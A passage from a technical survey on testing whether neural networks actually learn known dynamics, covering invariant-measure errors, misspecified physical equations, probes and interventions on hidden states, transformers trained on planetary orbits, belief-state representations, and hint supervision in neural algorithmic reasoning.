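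Göring and colleagues define two errors on this basis. Their statistical error is a Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions, combined over many starting states. Their topological error is the share of starting states from which the model's long-run behaviour fails at least one of three checks:

- Each Lyapunov exponent has the correct sign.
- The largest exponent is close to its true value.
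- The predicted attractor lies close to the true one.

If a model fails to reproduce an attractor, both errors grow in proportion to the size of that attractor's basin. A test that starts every trajectory in the same basin would not detect the problem.

Chen, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed machine learning for reconstruction of dynamical systems*, use the invariant measure for training as well. Their data are a cloud of observed states with no record of the order in which they occurred. For a system with velocity v and random disturbances of strength D, the long-run density ρ satisfies

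∇·(ρv) = D∇²ρ

This is the steady-state Fokker–Planck equation. It balances the flow of probability due to the dynamics against its spreading due to noise. Estimating ρ directly is hard in many dimensions, so they estimate the score s = ∇ log ρ, which points towards more common states. Dividing the equation by ρ gives

∇·v + v·s = D(∇·s + |s|²)

One network learns s from the data, and a physics-informed network then fits a velocity to the equation. Chen, Das and colleagues report accurate invariant measures and realistic dynamics for systems with up to five dimensions, including the Lorenz system.

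The distribution alone does not determine the motion. For example, the states of a noisy, damped oscillator with velocity v = Jz − Dz form a round cloud centred on the origin. The velocity v = −Dz, which has no rotation, produces exactly the same cloud. One version of the method obtains a unique answer by choosing the velocity field with the least energy, which here is the one without rotation. A model can therefore match the invariant measure perfectly and still not oscillate.

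A test of long-run behaviour should also compare the mix of frequencies in the predicted and true trajectories, because it depends on the order of the states. Pointwise error remains useful over the first few Lyapunov times, before even a correct model would lose track of the true trajectory.

### When the known equations are wrong

Suppose a designer fixes the oscillator's frequency at 1, but the real frequency is 1.1. The phase error grows by 0.1 radians per unit of time and reaches one radian at time 10. At that point the model predicts a displacement of cos 10, or about −0.84, when the true value is cos 11, or about 0.004. The model's residual is still zero because the model follows the assumed equation exactly.

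A network can reach a low training loss and still give the wrong solution if its equation contains the wrong parameter. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes networks that were trained to model flow in a box-shaped cavity using the wrong Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces. When the true value was 400, errors of 5% to 100% in this number changed the solution by 26% to 71%. The losses ranged from 0.0071 to 0.0089, compared with 0.0088 for the correct equation. A 5% change in the Reynolds number should have little effect on the actual flow, so imperfect training probably caused part of the difference in the solutions.

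In a case with a true Reynolds number of 100, the researchers calculated the trained networks' residuals at a range of Reynolds numbers. The residual was lowest near 100 for networks trained with the correct value, and near 150 for those trained with 150. This check can reveal that a program used a different value from the one its designer intended, but not whether the intended value is correct for the real fluid.

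Enforcing an approximate equation can be better than enforcing none when data are limited or noisy. If short, noisy recordings determine the oscillator's frequency only to within about 0.2, assuming a frequency of 1 when the true value is 1.1 is usually more accurate than estimating it from the recordings. If better data determine the frequency to within 0.02, the assumed value's error of 0.1 is five times that margin.

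Several experiments combined an imperfect physical model with an echo state network. The trained readout can use both, so it can correct the physical model or rely on it less:

- In *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes* (2018), the researchers varied the error in one parameter of the Lorenz equations. Over the wide range they tested, the combination predicted much better than either part alone, even when the physical model was very poor by itself.
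- *Correcting model error bias in estimations of neuronal dynamics* (2025) reports successful corrections to a neuron model with parameters that were wrong by up to 1,000%.
- In *Predicting two-dimensional spatiotemporal chaotic patterns with optimized high-dimensional hybrid reservoir computing* (2025), the readout for one of two variables still relied more on the physical model than on the network at the largest error tested. This shows how much the readout used the physical model, but not how much accuracy it gained.

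Building a badly wrong equation into a model can make its predictions less accurate than using no equation. *Multi-resolution partial differential equations preserved learning framework for spatiotemporal dynamics* (2022) compares three networks on Burgers' equation at new parameter values. A network with incomplete but correct terms was more accurate than an ordinary one, while a network with completely wrong terms was less accurate. The wrong terms also made the network's errors vary less across the 100 test trajectories, so close agreement between predictions did not mean they were right. Oddo's built-in spring equation also did worse than an ordinary GRU when the real spring's properties drifted.

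*Understanding Generalization in Physics Informed Models through Affine Variety Dimensions* (2025) distinguishes error caused by limited data, which physical constraints can reduce, from error that remains because a model cannot represent the true solution. In a test where the model was built from unsuitable functions, its inability to represent the solution accounted for 1.430 of a total squared error of 1.435. Increasing the number of functions from 17 to 33 hardly changed the result.

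One remedy is to learn a correction to the equation. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) add a trained correction to the residual and fit it together with the measurements. They report much smaller errors on four kinds of problem, including Burgers' equation and cavity flow. For the oscillator, the right correction would be an extra force of −0.21q, which the designer needs measurements to learn.

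### A test protocol

A fair test has to separate the effect of the constraint from differences in model size, training and luck. For the pendulum, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Before training, set aside later times, larger release angles, new lengths and trajectories that go over the top. Change one of these at a time, then test some combinations. Include several distances from the training range, because Bonfanti and colleagues' networks would have passed a test just beyond its edge.
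2. Choose the penalty weight and other settings on separate validation data. If the designer chooses them on the test conditions, those conditions no longer measure extrapolation.
3. Train an unconstrained model of equal size on the same data, with the same effort spent on tuning. Where possible, give it the same integrator and starting information. Report training time too, since constraints can make training much slower.
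4. Remove one component at a time. For example, keep the integrator but replace the known force with a learned one, a comparison missing from Phy-SSM's published ablation.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread as well as the average. Trede and colleagues used 10 runs per setting, and Göring and colleagues used 50. Repeated runs on one trajectory measure only the variation in training, so the test also needs many starting points.
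6. Repeat the comparison with deliberate errors in the equations, such as frequencies that are wrong by 1%, 5% and 10%, and with different amounts of data. This shows how wrong the equations can be before the unconstrained model does better.

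## Checking whether the hidden state carries the dynamics

Even thorough prediction tests check only a model's outputs, which can be right when the hidden state does not follow the known law. To check the hidden state itself, a researcher can try to decode physical quantities from it, fine-tune the model (train it further) on a new task that depends on those quantities, or change the state and see whether the predictions change as the law requires.

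Many of the studies use transformers, which do not carry a hidden state from one step to the next. Instead, at each step, a transformer computes internal vectors, called activations, from the earlier inputs within a fixed window, called the context. Researchers apply the same checks to these activations.

### Decoding a quantity with a probe

A probe is a small model that estimates a known quantity from the hidden state. The researcher freezes the original model's weights, collects hidden states for which she knows the true value, and fits the probe to them. A linear probe for the oscillator's momentum has the form

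p̂ = w·h + b

where fitting sets w and b. The usual score is R² on new data. A linear probe can undo a linear change of coordinates, so the hidden state need not be in physical units.

A high probe score shows that a simple formula can extract the quantity from the hidden state. The same may be true of the raw inputs, so the researcher should fit a second probe to them for comparison. Fitting a third probe to shuffled values of the quantity checks that the probes are not so flexible that they could fit anything.

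A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may get the right answer by another method. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives the example of a transformer that has to find y₂ = wx₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂. It can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can get the same answer without computing w, by multiplying y₁ by x₂/x₁.

The model may also store the quantity in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A larger, nonlinear probe might succeed, but it might do so by calculating the quantity from other information. In *RigidBench* (2026), linear probes of the video model Wan recovered objects' positions well and their velocities poorly. But Li and colleagues found that an adapted version of Wan reproduced the way a pendulum's period grows with the size of its swing, so poor velocity recovery by a linear probe does not rule out realistic motion.

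### A momentum that the model never uses

A high score can also mislead, as a version of the clock model shows. Its hidden state holds the last two displacements, q(n−1) and q(n), and a clock τ that increases by 0.1 at every step. The model forecasts the next displacement as cos(τ + 0.1), which is exactly right for a mass released from (1, 0).

With steps of 0.1, the formula that gives the oscillator's momentum from two displacements becomes

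p(n) ≈ 9.967 q(n) − 10.017 q(n−1)

This formula is linear in two entries of the hidden state, so a linear probe decodes the momentum with an R² of 1. But the forecast depends only on τ, and the model never uses the momentum.

Reversing the momentum exposes this. At time 1, the displacement is 0.540, the momentum is −0.841 and the stored earlier displacement is 0.622. If the momentum is reversed to 0.841 and the current displacement stays the same, the stored earlier displacement must change to 0.454. The mass should now move outwards, so under the law, the next displacement should be 0.622 instead of 0.454. The table compares the clock model with two others that predict equally well before the change.

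| Rule for the next displacement | R² of the momentum probe | Forecast before the change | Forecast after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rotation of (q, p) | 1 | 0.454 | 0.622 |
| 2 cos Δ · q(n) − q(n−1) | 1 | 0.454 | 0.622 |
| cos(τ + 0.1) | 1 | 0.454 | 0.454 |

The second model has no separate entry for momentum but responds correctly because its two stored displacements together determine the momentum. The size of the response also matters, because a forecast of 0.55 would show that the model depends on the momentum but does not follow the oscillator's law.

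The researcher has to choose the change carefully. Moving the hidden state along the probe's direction w until the decoded momentum reaches 0.841 would also raise the current displacement to 0.624. The lawful forecast would then be 0.705, and a researcher who expected 0.622 would wrongly fail a correct model. Reversing the momentum also keeps the state on the unit circle, where all the training data lie. Setting the momentum to zero would move the state off the circle, and a trained network might then respond badly only because its training data included no such state.

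A designer who has reserved units for q and p can change their values directly. If the forecasts don't change, the readout is bypassing those units.

### Interventions on trained networks

In a trained network, the researcher usually has to find the right direction with a probe first. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, replace the decoded value with one from another real state, h′:

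h_new = h + u[u·h′ − u·h]

where u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. They then run the network for one step and measure how closely the change in its output follows the change in the quantity. As controls, they repeat the replacement along a random direction and along one fitted to shuffled values.

The main example is a network that predicts a pendulum's next state from its full current state. A linear probe decoded the energy with an R² of 1.00, but replacing the energy had almost no effect on the prediction, with a correlation of −0.01. The network can predict correctly without using the energy, because the angle and angular velocity already determine the next state. An intervention is a fair test of the dynamics only if it targets a quantity that the next state depends on in the known equations.

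Liao and Cao then trained a new output layer on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. Replacing the energy now changed the output with a correlation of 0.97. This shows only that the new output layer used the energy, because the rest of the network had not changed. It does not establish their conclusion that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity.

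They give more direct evidence that whether a model uses the relevant quantity matters for generalisation. They compared twelve models on a task with a misleading shortcut, and a probe decoded the quantity from every model with an R² of 1.00. Outside the training conditions, six models had an accuracy of 1.00 and the other six had an accuracy of 0.14. A score based on the interventions correlated with accuracy at 0.97, whereas the probe's R² was the same for both groups.

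Interventions can also be misleading. If a network stores several copies of a quantity, changing one may have little effect because the others remain. If a quantity is a weighted sum of the outputs, as total momentum is when the network predicts velocities, changing it can alter the outputs simply because of how it is defined. Liao and Cao treat that case separately.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set w to 0.5 inside 25 transformers trained on the task y = wx. The change worked fully in 4 models, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. They also trained transformers on oscillators with different frequencies and time steps. They concluded from probes and interventions that these transformers use the matrix exponential, the exact step described at the start.

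A cruder intervention adds noise to one part of a network at a time, which can show that the part matters but not which law it follows. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) added noise to each of the 30 blocks of a version of Wan in turn. The effect on the model's measure of physical plausibility was strongest in the early blocks but extended through the whole network.

### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

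In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits accurately, as Kepler did, also learns something like Newton's laws. They fine-tuned the model instead of probing it because, they argue, when a probe can decode several possible states, it cannot show which one the model uses.

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin. The model's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the previous position.

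In Newtonian mechanics, the relative positions, relative velocities and masses determine the next position. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer relies on this state when it has to generalise from a few examples. The kinds of function that a learning method tends to choose when data are limited are its inductive bias, so they call the test an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it changes the model's weights. For the orbits it works as follows:

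1. Create 100 small datasets. Each pairs 100 points from different orbits with numbers calculated by a linear formula from the true state, and the formula differs between datasets.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. Ask every copy for predictions on the same new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. Compare the result with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

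If m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −mean over datasets of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

Whatever the formula, every copy should make nearly the same prediction for two inputs with nearly the same state, and usually different predictions for inputs with very different states. If the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, the similarities between its predictions would match the oracle's. They did not match, and the transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

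### The false laws of gravitation

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force, which is a simple function of the Newtonian state. They first gave it 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of the solar system's eight planets. It predicted the remaining vectors poorly.

In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the size of the force. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions on new data. They repeated the search on five random samples of 1,000 points, which they call galaxies. The correct law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them.

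| Sample | Formula recovered from the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. When an oracle with access to the true state made the predictions, the same search recovered the correct law in all five samples. The search can therefore find the law when the predictions follow it.

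Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are stronger evidence that its predictions are poor than that its law changes between samples. All five describe the same fine-tuned model on samples from the same test set, so they may differ partly because the search for a formula is unstable when the predictions are inaccurate.

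### What the models grouped together

The same study tested models that carry a hidden state. In one task, a marker on a line of up to five positions moves left, moves right or stays still, and the model sees only the moves. For such tasks, one score measures how often fine-tuned copies of the model give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state. Another measures how often they give different answers for inputs that lead to different states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

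| Model, five positions | Same state, same answer | Different state, different answer |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 |

Every model chose legal moves 100% of the time, so ordinary performance did not reveal these differences. All the models that carry a state scored higher than the transformer.

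On the board game Othello, the models tended to group different boards that have the same legal moves. Predicting a legal move doesn't require distinguishing these boards, so ordinary training does little to make the model distinguish them.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, the first cause that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest for the orbit transformer's failure is its use of bins. Each bin's vector starts out random, so the vectors for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. In the published transformer, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the bin vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map can't calculate distances reliably, and so can't calculate gravity.

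They then changed three things, mostly in new transformers trained on simpler orbits.

The first was spatial smoothness, meaning that nearby positions should have similar representations. In experiments with sine waves, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

where D is the amount of training data and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using continuous coordinates removes the need to learn a map at all.

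The second was stability. With continuous coordinates, small errors built up over a rollout, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model much more robust, and a noise level of 0.1 worked best. Continuous coordinates then gave smaller errors than bins at every amount of data tested. Without the noise, bins could do better when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues chose them.

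Neither change was enough to produce an accurate representation of force. The third change, temporal locality, limited the context to the two most recent positions. The table gives approximate probe scores.

| Context | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape and orientation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context model Newtonian and the long-context model Keplerian, because the long-context model seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue it. The Keplerian model made more accurate long-range predictions, since using many past positions reduces the effect of noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian model would generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

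The force scores are weaker evidence of Newtonian computation than they appear. Over a short step Δ, Newton's law gives approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + Δ² × acceleration

If the activations contain the two past positions and an accurate forecast of the next, a linear probe can estimate the acceleration from those three positions, as it read the oscillator's momentum from two displacements. This would work even if the network had not calculated the force before making its forecast. Liu and colleagues ran no interventions to check whether it had.

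Their remedy also depends on the simpler data, in which all orbits had the same central mass, so two positions determine the next. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the sun's mass varied, and a model would need at least a third position to work out the strength of the sun's gravity.

### When the test changes the model

Fine-tuning can also alter what the researcher wants to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with probes of the frozen transformer. The table gives the results for force on 50 test sets outside the training conditions.

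| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2 |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 24.5 |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 0.88 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 81.5 |

The frozen transformer therefore contained a good deal of information about force, but full fine-tuning failed to carry it over to the new conditions. This weakens the argument that an imperfect map of the bins makes force impossible to represent, although an error of 24.5% is far too large for an exact law.

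Internò and colleagues traced the loss to the deeper layers. Fine-tuning changed the weights there by about 10%, and the new activations had little in common with the originals. They carried less information about speed and distance but still carried information about mass. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and Internò and colleagues argue that such narrow data made the model more likely to discard what it had learned about changing quantities.

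Fine-tuning can also make a bad model look good. In a simulated supernova, all the networks predicted the next state poorly, and a linear probe for energy had a mean error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced this to 18% because the network learned the new task during the test. A researcher who saw only the 18% figure might have concluded that the original network represented the energy.

The orbit comparison may overstate the damage because the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, may have been too high. Internò and colleagues list a rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues had tried rates only up to 0.0005, and chose 0.0002 for their force-vector test because it worked best on validation data.

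The two studies also measured different things. Internò and colleagues measured what information the transformer contained before fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues measured what it would do with a new task, so the changes during fine-tuning are part of their result. A transformer can contain information about force and still not use it when learning a new task.

It is still unknown whether the original transformer uses that information to predict orbits. Neither study, nor *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the force represented inside the network to test whether the predicted orbit would bend as Newton's law requires.

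## Requiring the state to follow a known computation

Any fixed procedure that computes the next hidden state from the current state and the input can serve as the known dynamics, even if it doesn't come from physics. Researchers have studied two such procedures closely: updating a belief by Bayes' rule, where the prior is the initial condition, and executing an algorithm step by step.

### Updating a belief

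Suppose a valve is either open or closed, and at each step it switches with probability 0.1. A sensor then reports its position correctly with probability 0.8. The model receives only these readings, so it has to carry a belief b, the probability that the valve is open given all the readings so far.

The update has two parts. The first allows for a possible switch:

p = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b)

The second applies Bayes' rule to the new reading. If the sensor reports "open", the new belief is

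b_new = 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]

If it reports "closed", 0.8 and 0.2 change places. With no reason to favour either position, the prior is 0.5.

| Step | Reading | p, before the reading | b, after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.500 |
| 1 | Open | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | Open | 0.740 | 0.919 |
| 3 | Closed | 0.835 | 0.559 |

Although the valve moves at random, the same readings always produce the same beliefs. The update is therefore a deterministic rule that takes the readings as input, like a Kalman filter for a system with two possible states.

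Write B(b, x) for the complete update with reading x, and b̂(n) for the number that a fixed readout extracts from the hidden state at step n. The loss that holds the hidden state to this rule has the same three parts as before:

L = w_data L_data + w_dyn · mean of [b̂(n+1) − B(b̂(n), x(n+1))]² + w_init [b̂(0) − 0.5]²

If the last two terms are zero, b̂ must take the values 0.5, 0.800, 0.919 and 0.559 in turn for the readings in the table. The designer could also compute the correct beliefs in advance and penalise the distance to them, which requires only the readings, not the valve's true positions.

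A constant belief can't satisfy this rule, because "open" and "closed" readings move the belief in different directions. But if the valve never switched, a constant belief of exactly 0 or 1 would satisfy Bayes' rule for any sensor readings, and only the initial condition would rule it out.

A wrong prior also does less harm when the valve can switch. A model that starts at 0.9 instead of 0.5 reaches 0.948 after one "open" reading and 0.960 after two, and the error in its belief shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.04. If the valve never switched, every "open" reading would add ln 4 to the log-odds, ln[b/(1 − b)], so the wrong prior would shift the log-odds by the same amount forever, much as a wrong starting state stays wrong in the frictionless oscillator.

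### Building in the belief update

A designer who knows the whole rule can use it as the state update, which makes it a hard constraint. Training is then useful only for what the rule doesn't cover, such as turning raw sensor data into readings.

pymdp's *Training a neural network to transform continuous into discrete observations*, a tutorial for a software library, works through such a case. An object moves along a line of five positions, and each position produces noisy points on a plane. The transition probabilities, the sensor probabilities and a uniform prior are fixed. An encoder has to learn which points belong to which position, and its gradients pass back through the Bayesian update.

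The first term of the loss measures how surprising the encoded readings are under the fixed model. A second term, with a weight of 8, penalises differences between each encoded reading and the one predicted from the previous belief and action. Training never uses the true positions, yet the share of positions inferred correctly rose from 49% to 96%. That score allows for any relabelling of the positions, although the known effects of moving forwards and backwards fit only one labelling. The demonstration used a single random seed and a model that matched its simulated world exactly.

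### Belief states in ordinary transformers

Ordinary training can also produce beliefs. In the valve example, the next reading is "open" with probability 0.26 + 0.48b, so a recurrent network can predict the readings as well as possible only if its hidden state determines b. A transformer has the earlier readings in its context and could in principle recompute the prediction from them each time.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for beliefs in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. Their data came from processes with known hidden states, so they could compute the correct belief after every sequence. For a belief written as a row of probabilities η, the update is

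η_new = ηT(x) / [sum of the entries of ηT(x)]

Each entry of T(x) is the probability of moving from one hidden state to another and producing symbol x. For an "open" reading from the valve, T has rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.40, 0.10), and dividing by the sum, 0.50, gives (0.8, 0.2), as in the table.

The first process Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states and three symbols. Each correct belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities, one per state, and together these beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's 64 final activations to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs, the fitted map sent every point to the triangle's centre, so the fitting alone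 did not produce the fractal.

The second process repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer who doesn't know where a group of three begins can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all the layers.

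Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers use these representations to perform Bayesian updates. The processes they studied had only three to five hidden states. For natural language, the full belief would have more dimensions than the activations, so a model could store only a compressed version. They cite a later project by Keenan Pepper that found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

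### Losses that make a state predictive

Researchers were adding losses for this purpose before transformers became common. In *Predictive-State Decoders*, Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network's internal state to predict future observations, alongside the network's usual task. They report better results with less data and fewer training iterations.

Transformers have a different problem. Hu and colleagues proved that training a transformer to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol) does not guarantee that its final activations summarise the past. Their Belief State Transformer adds a second transformer that reads the sequence backwards, which adds a lot of computation to training.

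Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, present a cheaper method called NextLat. A small network N predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector h from the current one and the next token x:

ĥ(t+1) = N(h(t), x(t+1))

L = L_token + λ₁ d(sg[h(t+1)], ĥ(t+1)) + λ₂ KL

L_token is the usual prediction loss. The function d behaves like a squared error for small differences and an absolute error for large ones. The KL term compares the token probabilities computed from h and ĥ. The stop-gradient, sg, prevents the transformer from reducing the loss by moving its next state towards an easy target. N can also predict several steps ahead by taking its own outputs as inputs. It isn't needed after training.

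Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token predictions and the state predictions are both perfect, h(t) contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The state gives the probabilities of the next token, and the state and that token together give the next state, so repeating these steps gives the probability of any future sequence. However, a vector that stored the entire history would also meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the state is compact or that its entries are probabilities.

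The states became more compact in the experiments. The first three result columns below come from transformers trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The last comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. The NextLat and multi-token prediction models were both trained to predict eight steps ahead.

| Training | Valid routes despite random detours | Same continuation from the same place | Effective dimensions of the state | Countdown puzzles solved |
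|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 85% | 0.65 | 160 | 33.1% |
| Several tokens | 95% | 0.64 | 58 | 57.3% |
| NextLat | 95% | 0.71 | 53 | 58.7% |

Multi-token prediction gave most of the same benefits at this range. NextLat's advantage was clearer when both methods predicted only one step ahead. It solved 54.8% of the puzzles, compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction and 42.3% for the Belief State Transformer. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, NextLat raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

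NextLat learns the update N, so it encourages the state to follow some consistent rule without specifying which one. A designer who knows the correct belief update could instead apply it to a reserved part of the state.

### The steps of an algorithm

An algorithm gives the designer a complete rule for updating the state. Breadth-first search, for example, explores a network outwards from a starting node. The state is the list of nodes reached so far, and the initial condition is a list containing only the starting node. Each step adds all the neighbours of the nodes already on the list.

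The CLRS benchmark, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers 30 such algorithms. Along with each problem and its answer, it supplies the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. A network applies the same update repeatedly, and a decoder predicts the next hint from its hidden state. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, give the usual loss as

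L = L_output + sum over steps t of L_hint(t)

During training, teacher forcing can supply the correct hint at every step. During testing, the network has to continue from its own predictions, usually on much larger problems. Researchers hope a network that has learned the right step can repeat it more times.

As in the physics-informed LSTM, the hint loss applies only to what the decoder reads from the hidden state and leaves the rest free.

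### The dispute over hints

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) argued that hints can do harm. Someone has to design them for every algorithm, and they can force a network to work sequentially when it could work in parallel. A network may also treat the hints as a separate task. In the paper's insertion-sort model, the intermediate predictions had little connection with the final answer.

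They kept the loop that decodes an intermediate result and feeds it back, but stopped supervising that result. On problems with 64 nodes, after training on at most 16, this model did better than the standard hint-trained model on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those 14 are sorting tasks, and they reported the same no-hint score for all four. For some tasks, they also added a loss that encourages similar internal states for inputs that an algorithm would treat the same way, such as two lists with the same relative order. With this loss, the sorting score rose from 90.7% to 98.7%.

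However, the standard model may not have used the hints well. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) used the hints to find different inputs that lead to the same next step of the algorithm, and trained the network to make the same prediction for each. In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's own comparison, this method beat their best no-hint results on 10 of the 17 tasks with scores for both.

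As of 2026, hints appear to help with some algorithms, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient in general. In *FloydNet* (2026), hints improved results on six CLRS tasks, including depth-first search, but not on most of the others. The models trained without hints had 32 to 80 layers, while those trained with hints had only 8 because of memory limits, so the comparison favoured the no-hint models. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that good hints are difficult to choose, since they need enough information to guide the network without unnecessary complexity.

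Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that a network trained with hints may largely ignore them. In the standard CLRS model for insertion sort, the hint loss hardly fell. They applied the final decoder to the hidden states at earlier steps and found that half of 64 lists were already sorted by step 4, while insertion sort needed 14 or 15 steps. Their plots cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with the 10,000 that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used, so longer training might have produced a better fit to the hints.

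They replaced each node's vector with one of a few discrete states after every step, which prevents small errors from building up in the hidden state. Trained on lists of 16 numbers, the model sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly. But without extra supervision of the algorithm's inner loop, it failed even on lists of 16. The design extends 2025 work by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, who had built a discrete model that does train on the correct intermediate states. That model achieved perfect results on larger inputs for several graph algorithms.

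A network that fits every hint in training can still fail later. In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) trained 23 copies of a recurrent network on breadth-first search, each with a different random seed. On deep, densely connected graphs, six copies followed the search correctly for a while and then marked nodes as reached too early. One was exact until step 16 and had marked every node as reached by step 17. All six had reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training examples.

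Those examples were shallow, with 99% needing at most five steps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi traced the failure to the free part of the hidden state, which drifted when nodes had unusually many connections. Resetting that part to zero every four steps, while keeping the list of reached nodes, repaired five of the six copies. Adding 200 dense examples to the training set removed all the failures in this model.

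They also tried blocking gradients between steps during training. None of the 23 copies trained this way failed, but the same change did not prevent failures in two other versions of the network. Breadth-first search needs no memory beyond the list of reached nodes, so a designer could remove the free state. Their version without it passed the same tests of depth.

### Training for the right response to a swap

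Hints make the correct intermediate values available in the network but do not ensure that it uses them. An intervention after training can test whether it does. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which uses the same kind of intervention to define a training loss.

The designer starts with a causal model C, a set of known rules that computes the answer through named variables. She assigns a group of hidden units U in the network N to a variable V in C. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. It runs both models on the base input but replaces V, and the units U, with the values they take for the source input. The loss compares the two results:

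L_swap = mean over pairs of d[C(base; V from source), N(base; U from source)]

Here d is an ordinary prediction loss. Gradients flow back through both runs of the network, so training adjusts how the network computes the swapped values and how it uses them.

In the valve example, V would be the belief. Suppose the base readings are "open, open" and the source readings are "closed, closed". The base belief is 0.919, so the probability that the next reading is "open" is about 0.70. After the swap, the belief is 0.081 and the network should predict about 0.30. A network that stores the correct belief in U but predicts from other units would still predict 0.70 and incur a loss.

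Geiger and colleagues give a small example that computes the logical AND of two inputs. One hidden unit should represent the first input and the other the second, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1:

u₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂, u₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network gives the right answer for all four inputs. For the base input (false, true), u₂ = 0.5. Replacing u₁ with its value for the source input (true, false), which is 0.45, gives a sum of 0.95. The output is therefore "false", although both variables are now true, because each unit contains a little of the wrong input. The network gave the right answer for 81.25% of all such swaps before training on them, and for 100% after a single update.

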